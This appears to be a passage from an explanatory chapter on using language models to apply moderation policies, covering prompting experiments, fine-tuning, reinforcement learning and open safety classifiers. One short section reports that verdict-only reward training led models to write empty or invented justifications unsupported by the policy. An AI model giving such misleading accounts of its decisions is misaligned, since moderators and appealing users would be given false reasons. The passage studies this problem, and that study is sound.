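The quickest way to apply a written rule is to paste it into a prompt along with the message in question. The platform still has to decide how much of the rule to paste, because a policy usually contains short definitions, some reasons for them and a long list of particular cases. The table builds up a prompt for a rule against insults, adding one of these at a time:

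| Level | Text added to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Label only | Harassment: the message insults or demeans a person. |
| With reasons | The rule exists so that people can take part without being attacked. It is not meant to keep the site polite or to protect anyone's opinions from criticism. |
| With detailed exceptions | Do not apply the label to swearing at an object or a situation, to harsh criticism of what somebody said or did, or to an insult that the writer repeats in order to complain about it. |

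At every level, the prompt also contains the message and a request to answer "harassment" or "not harassment".

With only the label and its one-line definition, the model has to rely on whatever it learned about insults in training. It might flag "This printer is a useless piece of crap" because people often use that phrase about each other. The reasons are meant for cases that nobody thought to list, but general reasons can often support either decision. "Only an idiot would vote for this budget" is harsh on the budget's supporters. The statement that the rule isn't meant to keep the site polite gives the model some basis for leaving the comment up, but the supporters might feel attacked, which is a basis for taking it down. Exceptions are less flexible but more definite. With an exception for people complaining about an insult, the model can leave up "My boss called me a useless piece of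 crap in front of everyone" without having to work out the answer from the rule's purpose.

### What the details change

Majumdar and colleagues tested these three layers, which they call the what, the why and the how, on ModerationBench, a collection of 4,000 hand-labelled Bluesky posts that they released in September 2026. Bluesky's policy contains 177 rules, spread across 242 words of label definitions (what), 1,574 words of community guidelines (why) and 1,198 words on scope and exceptions (how). Other platforms divide their policies differently. Details take up about two thirds of X's policy and four fifths of Meta's, while TikTok's label definitions alone are almost as long as Bluesky's whole policy.

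The labelling instructions in this test are partly a reconstruction, because Bluesky doesn't publish the ones its human moderators follow. For labels such as nudity, the researchers had Claude Sonnet write rules based on the documentation of Hive, the outside software that Bluesky uses. For "rude", "intolerant" and "threat", they added short notes that drew on Bluesky's transparency report. The note on rudeness exempts harsh criticism that has some substance, and crude language that isn't an attack on a person or group.

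The posts come in four groups of 1,000. The first group is random, and the second contains posts that Bluesky had already labelled. The third contains posts that Bluesky had not labelled, although they closely resembled labelled ones. The researchers judged 34.6% of this third group unsafe. The fourth group comes from the official accounts of news organisations, universities, governments and charities, and contains nothing unsafe.

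When twelve general-purpose models had only the label definitions, they flagged far more of the random posts than the researchers did. Detailed rules cut flagging roughly in half in every model and raised F1 by up to 25%. The reasons reduced flagging in most models but not in Gemma 3 or Mistral, and adding them to the detailed rules slightly increased it in some others. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 each gave about 95% of random posts the same verdict, safe or unsafe, at every level. But changing the verdict on one or two posts in a hundred has a large effect on F1 when fewer than three in a hundred are unsafe.

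With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 reached the F1 of 0.60 reported earlier, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 both reached 0.52, and GPT-5.6 reached only 0.41 because it flagged too many harmless posts. Bluesky had missed all the unsafe posts among those that resembled labelled ones, and Gemini found 87% of them. The longer prompt added relatively little time and expense. Gemma's speed on posts with one image fell from about 61 a minute to 49. Labelling the whole benchmark with GPT-5.6 cost $63 instead of $17. With Gemini, the full policy cost $41, less than the $48 for definitions and details without the reasons, because the model reasoned less before answering.

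The models appeared to use only part of this text. When the researchers asked them to quote the passages behind their decisions on the already-labelled posts, Gemma never cited 50.3% of the 177 rules, Qwen and GPT-5.6 never cited 47.5%, and Gemini never cited 46.9%. The uncited rules may still be useful, because the guidelines cover copyright, financial scams and weapons sales, while the nine labels from which the researchers drew these posts do not. A model can also follow a rule without quoting it. Deleting a rule and checking whether any decisions change would be a better test of whether the models use it.

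Llama Guard, the safety model with its own fixed list of harms, performed poorly even with Bluesky's policy. On the random posts, its F1 rose only from 0.14 to 0.24, while Llama 4 Scout, the general model it was built from, reached 0.44 with the same policy. Llama Guard often passed targeted insults even though the policy defined them as rude. Shieldstral, a policy-conditioned safety model, flagged too many posts. It caught nearly all the unsafe ones but flagged 34% of all posts, for an F1 of 0.13. Mistral, a related general model from the same company, scored 0.35. Shieldstral's small size, 3 billion weights, may partly explain its low score.

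### Rules or examples

A few-shot prompt for the insult rule might include the complaint about the printer, labelled "not harassment", and the same words aimed at a colleague, labelled "harassment". Together, the examples show that the target matters without stating it. But if every harassing example contains a swear word and no harmless one does, the model may flag messages just because they contain swear words.

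Majumdar and colleagues compared the two approaches by keeping the label definitions and replacing the rest of the policy with examples. They supplied ten Bluesky-labelled posts for each of the nine labels, plus ten harmless posts. They tried choosing the labelled posts at random, choosing the most typical ones for each label, and looking up the ones most similar to the post under review.

The typical posts worked best as examples. Gemini 3.5 scored an F1 of 0.59 on random posts with them and 0.60 with the written policy, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample with 27 unsafe posts. GPT-5.6 also did about equally well with either (0.42 and 0.41). Qwen did worse with the examples, as did Gemma 4, which fell from 0.52 to 0.47 because it caught more of the unsafe posts but flagged many more harmless ones. Examples were also much more expensive, since every request had to include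 dozens of other posts, many with images. The cost of labelling the benchmark rose from $41 to $113 with Gemini and from $63 to about $2,000 with GPT-5.6, and Gemma took more than six times as long per post. When the two methods perform equally well, the written policy is the better choice because it is cheaper and easier for users to read.

Looking up similar posts was the worst way to choose examples. Averaged over ten models, the false-positive rate on random posts was 13.6% with typical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with similar ones. Many of the errors were harmless posts labelled "rude". Majumdar and colleagues suspect that the models were matching superficial features. The harmless examples may have made this worse. They all came from official accounts, such as universities, so a model shown rude posts full of swearing had no example of a person swearing harmlessly.

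Mazzoni and Failla (2026) found in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* that giving a model similar examples can help. They turned the ModerationBench posts into text and gave each model the five most similar posts from the benchmark, including harmless ones, with their hand-made labels. They tested Jev and Laya, two models that return a choice and a probability instead of written text. Jev's F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.79. This gain may be slightly overstated, because a quarter of the benchmark consists of posts picked for their resemblance to labelled ones, which makes useful examples easy to find.

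The same researchers also tested adding examples to written rules. On a dataset built around Facebook's 41 hate-speech rules, a model had to name the exact rule that a sentence broke, or answer that it broke none. Jev was correct 29% of the time with the rules alone and 52% with five past decisions added. In six Reddit communities, its score rose from 53% to 65%. Laya improved only from 6% to 16% on the Facebook rules and got slightly worse on the Reddit ones. Larger models also have difficulty with Reddit's rules. GPT-5.2 scored at most 57.7% on the official test set for the Reddit data, where always answering "no rule broken" would score 50%.

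A study from outside moderation helps to explain when examples are worth including. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, took three codebooks from experimental economics and sent four models about 703,000 requests, varying what the prompt contained and how it was laid out. One task was to spot promises in chat messages. The other two were to grade how many steps ahead a player was thinking. These are GPT 5.4's rates of agreement with human annotators:

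| Prompt | Promises | Strategic thinking, voting game | Strategic thinking, coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line descriptions | 73% | 47% | 50% |
| Full written codebook | 74% | 81% | 81% |
| One-line descriptions and examples | 90% | 85% | 70% |
| Full codebook and examples | 88% | 84% | 82% |

The grades of strategic thinking come from a technical theory, so the prompt had to explain them, with either the codebook or a good set of examples. The coordination-game codebook had only five examples, too few to replace the text. With promises, the written codebook added almost nothing because the model had already learned what a promise is. It presumably hadn't learned where these particular annotators drew the line, and 21 examples showed it. Harassment is probably more like promises than like game theory, because most people know roughly what the word means and the difficulty is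 in the borderline cases.

Fuller rules can still beat examples on subjects like this. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes a system that researches a harm on the web and drafts a policy for it. With two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the drafted policies gave better F1 scores than either short definitions or human-written examples in all five categories tested. The gains were largest for violence, harassment and self-harm. *Case as Judge* (2026) instead decides each new item by a vote among 16 past cases, with no written rule at that stage. This method beat a prompt with a fixed set of examples by a wide margin. The evidence doesn't support a general preference for rules or examples. A sensible default is to write the rule in full and add a few examples near the boundary, including some harmless posts that look harmful.

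### Asking the model to reason first

A developer can also ask the model to reason step by step before giving a label, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, illustrates this with the sentence "He's one of those people". A classifier that labels it directly will often miss the insult. A model that reasons first might write that the phrase refers to a minority group and implies that its members are undesirable, and then label the sentence hate speech.

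The example also shows how reasoning can go wrong. The sentence doesn't mention a minority, and he could simply be someone who gets to the airport four hours early. Reasoning helps a model combine the facts it has, such as an earlier message and an exception in the policy. If a fact is missing, the model may make one up and then reason correctly from it.

For the insult rule, the reasoning steps might be to identify the target, check each exception and only then choose a label. Steps for manipulation can be more elaborate, with the model also considering what the speaker wants. Çelebi and Penczynski found that for GPT 5.4, a strong model, setting reasoning to high made no significant difference on any of the three tasks when the prompt included the complete codebook. When the prompt had only one-line descriptions, reasoning improved agreement by 9.5 percentage points on promises and 19.7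 on the coordination games, but reduced it by 11.5 on the voting game, apparently because the model was reasoning about categories that nobody had explained to it. The other three models gained 6.5 to 9.4 points from reasoning on promises, even with the full codebook.

### When the wording matters

When a prompt replaces a labelled dataset, small choices of wording can become enforcement decisions. Palla and colleagues list this as one of five challenges in *Policy-as-Prompt*. They begin with how hard it is to turn a policy written for people into text that works for a model. Human readers share a lot of background that the policy leaves unstated. An annotator's occasional misreading could also have little effect on a large labelled dataset, whereas a misreading of the prompt affects every post.

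Their second challenge is sensitivity to wording and format. They tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 2,115 requests that users of a music platform had typed to create playlists. They rewrote the policy in several styles without meaning to change its content. A version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and a wordy version was the least. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise one were almost equally accurate, at 78.9% and 79.0%, but gave different answers to some of the same requests. A change of punctuation can therefore affect particular users even when average accuracy barely changes. Adding facts and examples to the policy improved accuracy overall, but more in some categories than in others.

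The remaining challenges are organisational. Platforms may begin to prefer rules that a model can follow easily over rules that suit their communities. Palla and colleagues compare this to the American television code of the 1950s and 1960s, which pushed local stations towards the same standards. Engineers who edit a prompt may be changing policy without any training in it, and policy writers now need to understand how models behave. When a decision is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the wording, the model or the combination caused the error. Palla and colleagues recommend a version history that records every edit to the prompt and the reason for it. This seems worth doing whatever one thinks of the other challenges, because it takes very little effort and nobody can reconstruct the history later.

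Practitioners were giving advice on wording well before most of these experiments. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) drew on their experience running safety teams at OpenAI and Facebook to recommend headings, lists and bold type for defined terms, with separate definitions for concepts such as "protected class". They also advised putting permitted content before prohibited content, and exclusions before inclusions, because models seemed to go through a policy in order and stop at the first category that fitted.

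The advice on layout matters less with current models. In Çelebi and Penczynski's experiment, switching between headings, lists and plain prose had almost no significant effect on any of the four models once the prompt contained the full codebook. Paraphrasing the text changed accuracy by less than one percentage point when the prompt had no examples. Long passages of irrelevant text did not affect GPT 5.4. Telling the model to act as an expert made no significant difference by itself, although a sentence naming the subject of the task sometimes added about three points. Layout and framing mattered more when the prompt had only one-line descriptions, especially for the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B. Even then, no layout was consistently better, so a developer could not have known in advance which to choose.

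Some of the apparent effect of wording is noise. Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies in which researchers ran the same prompt on the same items 30 to 50 times and saw 8% to 12% of the labels change. Running one prompt twice before comparing it with another helps show how much of the difference between them could be noise.

People are also sensitive to wording, though less than models are to some trivial changes. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave the same altered instructions to people recruited online and to five open models, all several years behind the current ones. The tasks were to rate how offensive a text was and to name an emotion. For each change in the instructions, they measured how much the distribution of answers changed, with 0 meaning no change.

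Replacing the answer options with different ones affected both people and models, which is hardly a fault because new options make a new question. Reversing the order of the options in the offensiveness task moved Mixtral's answers by 0.48, more than any other change in that comparison, although the meaning was the same. Typing errors in the labels also affected the models more than the people. Swapping one conjunction for another barely affected the models. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, was the steadiest overall.

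Only ten human annotators answered each version, and their answers would have varied anyway, so Li and colleagues used a statistical test to allow for this. Answers about offensiveness changed significantly when the options were in reverse order, when the instructions included definitions or when people were asked for a confidence score. Capital letters and a typing error made no significant difference to those answers, but a typing error in the labels did when people were naming emotions. A platform that tests how sensitive its prompts are to wording should probably test its guidelines for human annotators in the same way.

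Together, these experiments suggest that wording matters most when the model is small or the prompt leaves a lot unsaid, and less when a strong model has a complete rule. Çelebi and Penczynski suggest using this as a check. If rewording that keeps the meaning changes the labels, the prompt is probably missing something, which is the same idea as binocular labelling. However, they tested only messages on which two annotators had agreed, which left out the most disputed cases. A harassment policy is also looser than a codebook based on game theory. For moderation, it is safer to assume that wording still matters for borderline posts and to keep a set of difficult posts for testing every new version of the prompt.

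### What a better prompt can fix

The easiest problem to fix is a missing exception. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a short policy that divided posts into hate speech, offensive and normal. Among posts that mentioned a protected group but were not hateful, the model labelled 41% as hate speech. It often made this mistake with reclaimed words, African American English and general insults.

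A second model, Gemini 4 Argon, then examined the errors on 480 labelled posts and wrote ten more rules. Within each section of the policy, the model checks exceptions before violations, and every rule includes a note on when not to apply it. On 500 new posts, the false-positive rate for the protected groups fell from 41% to 17%. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, rose from 0.59 to 0.68. Badhe works at Google, which makes both models, but the rules also helped GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that was not used to write them. This suggests that the gap was in the policy. Some of the new rules may simply describe the habits of the people who labelled the dataset, HateXplain, since they agreed only moderately with one another.

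New rules can also introduce errors. The ten rules corrected 79 of the 500 posts but caused errors on 37 that the model had previously got right. On a second dataset, the original policy mostly missed implied prejudice, so the new rules focused on violations. Macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.74, but false positives among non-hateful posts about protected groups increased from two to five out of 27. A policy team that adds an exception after a complaint should therefore rerun the old cases as well as the one that prompted the complaint.

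A prompt helps less when the model is missing a fact. Suppose someone posts "Happy birthday, you useless piece of crap". The team can add an exception for teasing between friends, but the model still has to guess whether the poster and the recipient are friends. ModerationBench can't show how well models handle such cases, because the researchers judged every post without the conversation around it.

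Better wording also can't settle a question that the platform hasn't decided. One Bluesky post in the benchmark reads "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Both models were given the full policy. Gemma 4 labelled the post a threat and quoted the ban on promoting violence, while Qwen 3.5 labelled it safe and quoted the protection for provocative political opinion. Both passages are in the policy, and both are relevant. When two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements between these models, they agreed on which decision was better only modestly more often than chance (kappa 0.27). Another sentence about violent slogans would probably make the models agree, but someone at the platform has to decide whether to allow such slogans.

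## Training a model on labelled examples

Prompting leaves a model's weights as they were. A platform that wants a small, cheap model to apply its rules usually has to fine-tune one, and the simplest way to do that is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce labels that somebody has already assigned. Suppose a platform has 10,000 messages labelled under its rule against insults. Training then goes like this:

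1. A program puts each example into the same layout, with the policy first, then the message, then the correct label as the answer.
2. The model processes everything before the label and gives each possible answer a probability. For one message it might give "harassment" 0.3.
3. The program computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If "harassment" is correct, the loss is −ln 0.3 = 1.20. Had the model given it 0.9, the loss would be only 0.11.
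4. The program works out, for each weight it is training, which direction of change would reduce the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction.
5. It repeats this in small batches, usually going through the whole collection several times, and then tests the model on messages it held back.

Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), at the chip company NVIDIA, publish a recipe of this kind in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*. They started from Google's Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion weights, and trained it on five passes through examples covering 24 categories of harm, including harassment, misinformation and manipulation. Like most teams with limited hardware, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a grid of 2,000 by 2,000 weights, or 4 million numbers, LoRA at their setting of rank 8 would train two added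 strips of 2,000 by 8, or 32,000 numbers in total. LoRA seems to lose little compared with training all the weights. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, trained a safety model both ways and found no significant difference.

### What the labels teach

The loss measures only how well the model predicts the labels, so anything that helps predict them reduces it, even if it has nothing to do with the rule. Suppose 100 of the training messages contain the word "idiot" and annotators labelled 90 of them harassment. A model that gives "harassment" a probability of 0.9 whenever it sees the word has an average loss of 0.33 on these messages, compared with 0.69 if it always gave a probability of 0.5. This is more than halfway to a perfect loss of zero, yet the model has learned nothing about insults. It would have to learn the difference between insults and other uses of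 the word from just ten messages, such as "I felt like an idiot".

The model also learns annotators' habits from their labels. Sap and colleagues found that conservative annotators were more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A model trained on such ratings can learn to treat the dialect as evidence of toxicity, even though nobody wrote such a rule. If annotators consistently misread an exception, the model will learn that mistake too.

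Including the policy in every training example doesn't solve this. If the policy is always the same, it doesn't help the model tell one message from another, so the model can ignore it without becoming less accurate on the training examples. This is probably part of why Llama Guard, which learned one fixed list of harms, does so badly with a policy that someone else supplies.

The obvious remedy is to vary the policy during training, and Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) test this fairly directly in *GSPR*. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small Alibaba model from 2024, on the same data and rewarded both for correctly judging examples safe or unsafe. One copy always saw the same list of policies, while the other saw lists that changed from example to example. On four datasets that neither had trained on, the two copies were about equally accurate at judging safety (91.6% and 92.8%).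 But the copy with the fixed list named the correct category only 25% of the time, while the copy with changing lists did so 74% of the time. The second copy's training prompt also explicitly asked for the category, which may account for some of the gap.

### Contradictory examples

Chakrabarti and colleagues take this idea further with CoPE, which they released in December 2025. They call their method contradictory example training. The model sees the same content under several policies that label it differently, as in this invented example:

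| Policy | "The mayor is a useless piece of crap" | "My neighbour is a useless piece of crap" |
|---|---|---|
| Bans threats of violence | No violation | No violation |
| Bans insults | Violation | Violation |
| Bans insults, except of elected officials | No violation | Violation |

A model has to use the policy to get all six of these labels right. If it uses only the message, it can get at most four, by always passing the remark about the mayor and always flagging the one about the neighbour.

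Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote a moderately strict policy for each of seven harms, then four others that were worded differently and ranged from very permissive to very strict. For some harms they also made versions that changed only one detail, such as dropping one group from the list of protected groups. They ended up with about 15 to 25 policies per harm, each with its own labels for the same posts. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 to answer with a single 1 or 0.

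The method needs precise policies, so the team first put theirs through binocular labelling. A vague policy doesn't determine the correct label, so the model will fall back on a general impression of what looks offensive. For training, a silly rule that everybody applies in the same way is more useful than a sensible one that people interpret differently.

These are the scores that the team reported for CoPE and for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model that received the same policies in its prompt:

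| Test | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% | 93% | 91% | 97% | 78% | 87% |
| Hate speech (Ethos, a public dataset) | 80% | 88% | 84% | 91% | 78% | 84% |
| Incivility | 93% | 87% | 90% | 64% | 89% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 83% | 89% | 95% | 72% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 83% | 93% | 88% | 84% | 93% | 88% |
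| Harassment | 69% | 78% | 73% | 100% | 17% | 30% |

On harassment, GPT-4o never flagged a harmless message but missed about five in six harassing ones. For every 100 harassing messages, CoPE caught 78 and raised about 35 false alarms. Its F1 of 73% is much higher than GPT-4o's 30%, but well below its own results in other categories. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether their harassment labels were inconsistent or harassment is simply harder to detect, and both could be true.

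The comparison also favours CoPE. On every test set except Ethos, the correct labels came from the team that produced CoPE's training data, using the same process, so CoPE had been trained on that team's way of reading policies and GPT-4o had not. The two models tied on Ethos, which other researchers built.

The team tested CoPE on posts and policies held back from training, but those policies were variants of the training ones and covered the same seven harms. The scores therefore don't show how CoPE would handle a policy on a different subject. They also cover only English and only policies that different people already apply the same way, which leaves out many of the disputes that make harassment difficult to moderate.

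### Rewarding the model's own answers

Labels are slow to produce. At Meta, policy writers start by labelling a few hundred examples, and reviewers then need about two months of training before they produce a few hundred expert labels a week. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to get more out of each label. They tested reinforcement learning on three moderation tasks from Meta's products, which they don't name, using small Qwen models from 2025.

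In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, including its reasoning, and a program scores them. Training makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody has to write a model explanation for the system to copy. Meta's team used a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the others in its group:

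advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. With four answers and a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, the results are:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
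| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A lone correct answer gets the strongest push. Four equal rewards teach the model nothing, whether the answers are all right or all wrong.

Before training, the team had Qwen3 8B answer each of 677 examples six times. It was right every time on 566 examples, wrong every time on 76, and gave a mix of right and wrong answers on 61. (These counts add up to 703, so at least one figure must be wrong.) Training on only the 61 mixed examples gave an F1 of 0.88, as good as the 0.87 from all 677. Training on only the easy examples, which the model had always got right, gave 0.79. Most of the easy examples would have produced groups of equal rewards, which helps to explain these results. Some would not have, because a model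 that is right six times may still get a later attempt wrong.

Examples that the model always got wrong give no training signal until an attempt succeeds, and in moderation, six wrong answers out of six may mean that the label is wrong. Liu and colleagues suspect that such examples add noise, although leaving out only these barely changed F1, from 0.87 to 0.86.

Larger groups make equal rewards less common. If a model gets a question right one time in ten, a group of eight answers will be all wrong 43% of the time, but a group of 64 almost never will. On one of Meta's tasks, the score rose from 0.17 with eight answers per question to 0.65 with 64, then slipped to 0.55 with 128. On another it rose only from 0.53 to 0.64, so the benefit varies a good deal between tasks.

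Across the three tasks, reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands. A company got this result on its own data, but the difference is large enough to matter to any platform with few expert labels. On one task, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct answers from 72% to 82%, mostly by making the model more consistent in choosing answers it could already produce. But it can't teach the model that a phrase is a coded insult if the model doesn't know this and never guesses it, because there is then no correct answer to reward.

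### Explanations that shrink

When Meta's team rewarded only the final verdict, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to under 50. Many became an empty remark followed by "true" or "false". Factual errors also appeared to fall, but only because the explanations contained fewer facts. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand kept the explanations from shrinking this way, but the model then wrote plausible reasons for the correct verdict that had no basis in the policy. A moderator who relied on those reasons to answer an appeal would give the user a false account of the decision.

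To solve this, the team rewarded four things equally: a correct verdict, the right format, a reasonable length and sound reasoning. Another language model or a person checked the reasoning against a rubric, a list of specific questions such as whether the model had correctly compared two profile pictures. On the first task, Qwen3 8B had an F1 of 0.49 with rewards for only verdict and format. Adding the length reward made no difference, and adding the rubric raised it to 0.61. Qwen2.5-VL 7B rose from 0.47 to 0.54 with the length reward, then to 0.60 with the rubric. The margins of error are wide and overlap, but both models improved.

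A rubric may help partly because it rewards sound reasoning as well as a correct verdict. If only the verdict counts, two answers with the same correct verdict earn the same reward. Under the formula, an answer that also has sound reasoning earns 1.00 and one that doesn't earns 0.75, so the model can still learn from a question it already gets right.

The length of an explanation is a poor guide to its quality. The best version of GSPR built on Qwen2.5 averaged 34 words per response, down from 291 before reinforcement learning, while the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 81.9% to 85.7%. Li and colleagues had rewarded it for naming the correct category as well as for the verdict. When they left out the category reward and their preliminary fine-tuning, a Qwen3 version averaged 1,374 words per response, and nearly a third of its responses mixed languages. A better guide is whether the explanation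 identifies the right rule, which a program can check when the examples have category labels.

### Open models that accept any policy

Several companies have released policy-conditioned models that anyone can download. Besides Nemotron and Shieldstral, these include SingGuard (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (October 2025).

| Model | Maker | Weights | How it learned to follow a policy | Reasons before answering |
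|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 or 120 billion | Builds on an internal tool that learned by reinforcement | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | 4 billion | Supervised fine-tuning, partly on pairs of policies and verdicts | Optional |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | 3 billion | Supervised fine-tuning on the same text with different questions | No |
| SingGuard | Ant Group | 2, 4 or 8 billion | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on edited rules | Optional |

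Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI rewarded for consistent judgements on policy-labelling tasks. Extra training modestly improved the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives its F1 score as 82.9% on the company's 2022 moderation dataset, compared with 78.7% for the model it came from, and 79.9% on ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot conversations, compared with 75.9%. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports low accuracy for both the larger model (46.3%) and GPT-5 (43.2%) on an internal test with multiple policies.

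In an outside comparison, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard did worse than Qwen3 8B, a general model less than half its size with no safety fine-tuning. On the eight datasets that Li and colleagues used, gpt-oss-safeguard gave the correct verdict 80% of the time on one set of four and 89% on the other, while Qwen3 8B scored 84% and 93%. The labels came from earlier projects whose annotators may not have applied the policies exactly as the prompts stated them, so a model that followed the prompts closely could have been marked wrong.

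Shieldstral was trained on texts paired with questions that should get different answers. For example, a message urging someone to set a building on fire while people sleep inside is labelled "yes" for encouraging violence and "no" for a neighbouring category. Training on public datasets alone gave an F1 of 61.1% on unseen categories. Adding 4.4 million generated examples raised this to 84.4%, and blending several versions of the model raised it further. The finished model scored 91.3% on a separate test of unfamiliar categories, where gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1%.

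Shieldstral's F1 of 0.13 on random Bluesky posts is hard to reconcile with that. The mix of content probably explains much of the difference. About 62% of the examples in the makers' validation set were violations, compared with 2.7% of the Bluesky posts, so a tendency to flag too much lowered the score far less in their own evaluation. The policies also differed, because Shieldstral trained on short questions and Bluesky's policy is about 3,000 words long.

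SingGuard's makers tested what happens when the rules change. They wrote 2,000 examples in four equal groups and measured how often each model gave the verdict that the current rules required:

| Situation | Qwen3-VL 8B | Qwen3 32B, reasoning | SingGuard, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally harmful, and a new rule forbids it | 52% | 65% | 76% |
| Normally harmless, and still allowed | 94% | 93% | 92% |
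| Normally harmful, but now allowed | 74% | 74% | 72% |
| Normally harmless, but now forbidden | 38% | 52% | 57% |
| Average | 65% | 71% | 74% |

SingGuard outperforms the general models only at enforcing new prohibitions, not at leaving content up once the rules permit it. It still misses 43% of normally harmless content that a new rule forbids. Platforms rely on this ability when they quickly add a rule in response to a new kind of abuse. The larger general model comes within three points of SingGuard on average without any special training.

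Nemotron has a similarly narrow lead. Singh and colleagues report that it averages an F1 of 0.85 on custom policies, against 0.83 for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3. Having it reason first didn't change the average, but raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 on a policy for a game and lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 on one for films. Its main attraction is speed, as it applies a custom policy in about 33 milliseconds without reasoning.

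A dedicated classifier is still likely to be worth the labelling effort for a stable rule applied to millions of posts a day. A policy-conditioned model makes more sense if the rule may change next month. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for nuanced subjects where labels are scarce and speed matters less.

### Learning from annotators who disagree

These methods all assume that each example has one correct label, and the people who build the training sets often discard examples that don't. Calvi and colleagues removed public examples when a language model rejected the existing label. Bai and colleagues kept automatically labelled examples only if several models agreed. This filtering removes many mistakes, but it also removes posts that people disagree about, and the choice of which posts to remove depends on the checking models' judgements.

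The alternative is to train on the spread of labels. Suppose three of five annotators call a message harassment. With a majority label, the loss is −ln p, where p is the model's probability for "harassment", and the model does best by pushing p towards 1. With the spread as the target, the loss becomes:

loss = −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when p is 0.6. It rises to 1.23 when p is 0.95, so training now penalises confident predictions on messages the annotators disagreed about.

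Five people are a small sample, though. If 60% of all users would call the message harassment, the majority of a random panel of five will vote the other way 32% of the time. The spread also doesn't show who disagreed. A probability of 0.6 could mean that everyone found the message borderline, or that nearly all of its targets found it threatening and most other people didn't.

A model can keep that information if it learns to predict each annotator's labels separately. In a common design, annotators share most of the network, but each has a small separate output trained only on that person's labels. This requires a fair number of labels from each annotator and can't directly predict the judgements of people who never labelled anything. Developers can use demographic traits to estimate those judgements, but Maurer and colleagues found that most traits had little clear effect on their own,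 so a prediction of "what women think" may be mostly noise.

The model's own confidence cannot replace either method. Meta's team found that after a model had reasoned to a verdict, its stated probability was usually close to 0 or 1. Averaging over four attempts produced more moderate probabilities and raised recall by five percentage points on one task, with precision held at 90%. But that average measures how often the model reaches a given verdict, which may have little to do with how many people would agree with it.

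Some developers preserve a little of the disagreement with a third label. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labels content safe, unsafe or controversial, and lets the platform decide how to treat the last group. In tests by Bai and colleagues on toxic prompts in many languages, treating controversial content as unsafe raised recall from 35% to 83%, while precision fell from 98% to 90%. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the same choice lowered F1 from 0.80 to 0.68. Neither setting is correct in general, because the datasets use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe.

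Predicting individual opinions leaves the platform with a similar choice about whose opinions to count. Suppose a model predicts that 80% of the group a joke is about would call it harassment, and 30% of everyone else would. If the group makes up a fifth of the platform's users, a panel that mirrors the users gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40, so under majority rule the joke stays up. A panel drawn half from the group gives 0.55, and the joke comes down. The first panel can be defended as representing everyone who uses the platform, and the second on the grounds that the people a joke targets are better placed to recognise the harm. More training data can make both predictions more accurate, but the platform still has to choose a panel. It should publish the panel's make-up, because changing the panel changes the moderation rule even if the written policy stays the same.

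## Recognising manipulation in conversation

A rule for recognising manipulation is harder to write than one for recognising insults. People disagree about what separates manipulation from ordinary persuasion, and most proposed answers depend on facts about the people involved that aren't in their messages.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Consider again the man who writes to his sister, "After everything I did when Mum died, you can't come to one dinner?" Suppose the dinner is on Friday and she has just told him she has an exam on Saturday morning. After his message, she apologises and agrees to come. Philosophers' accounts of manipulation give different reasons for saying that he did or didn't manipulate her.

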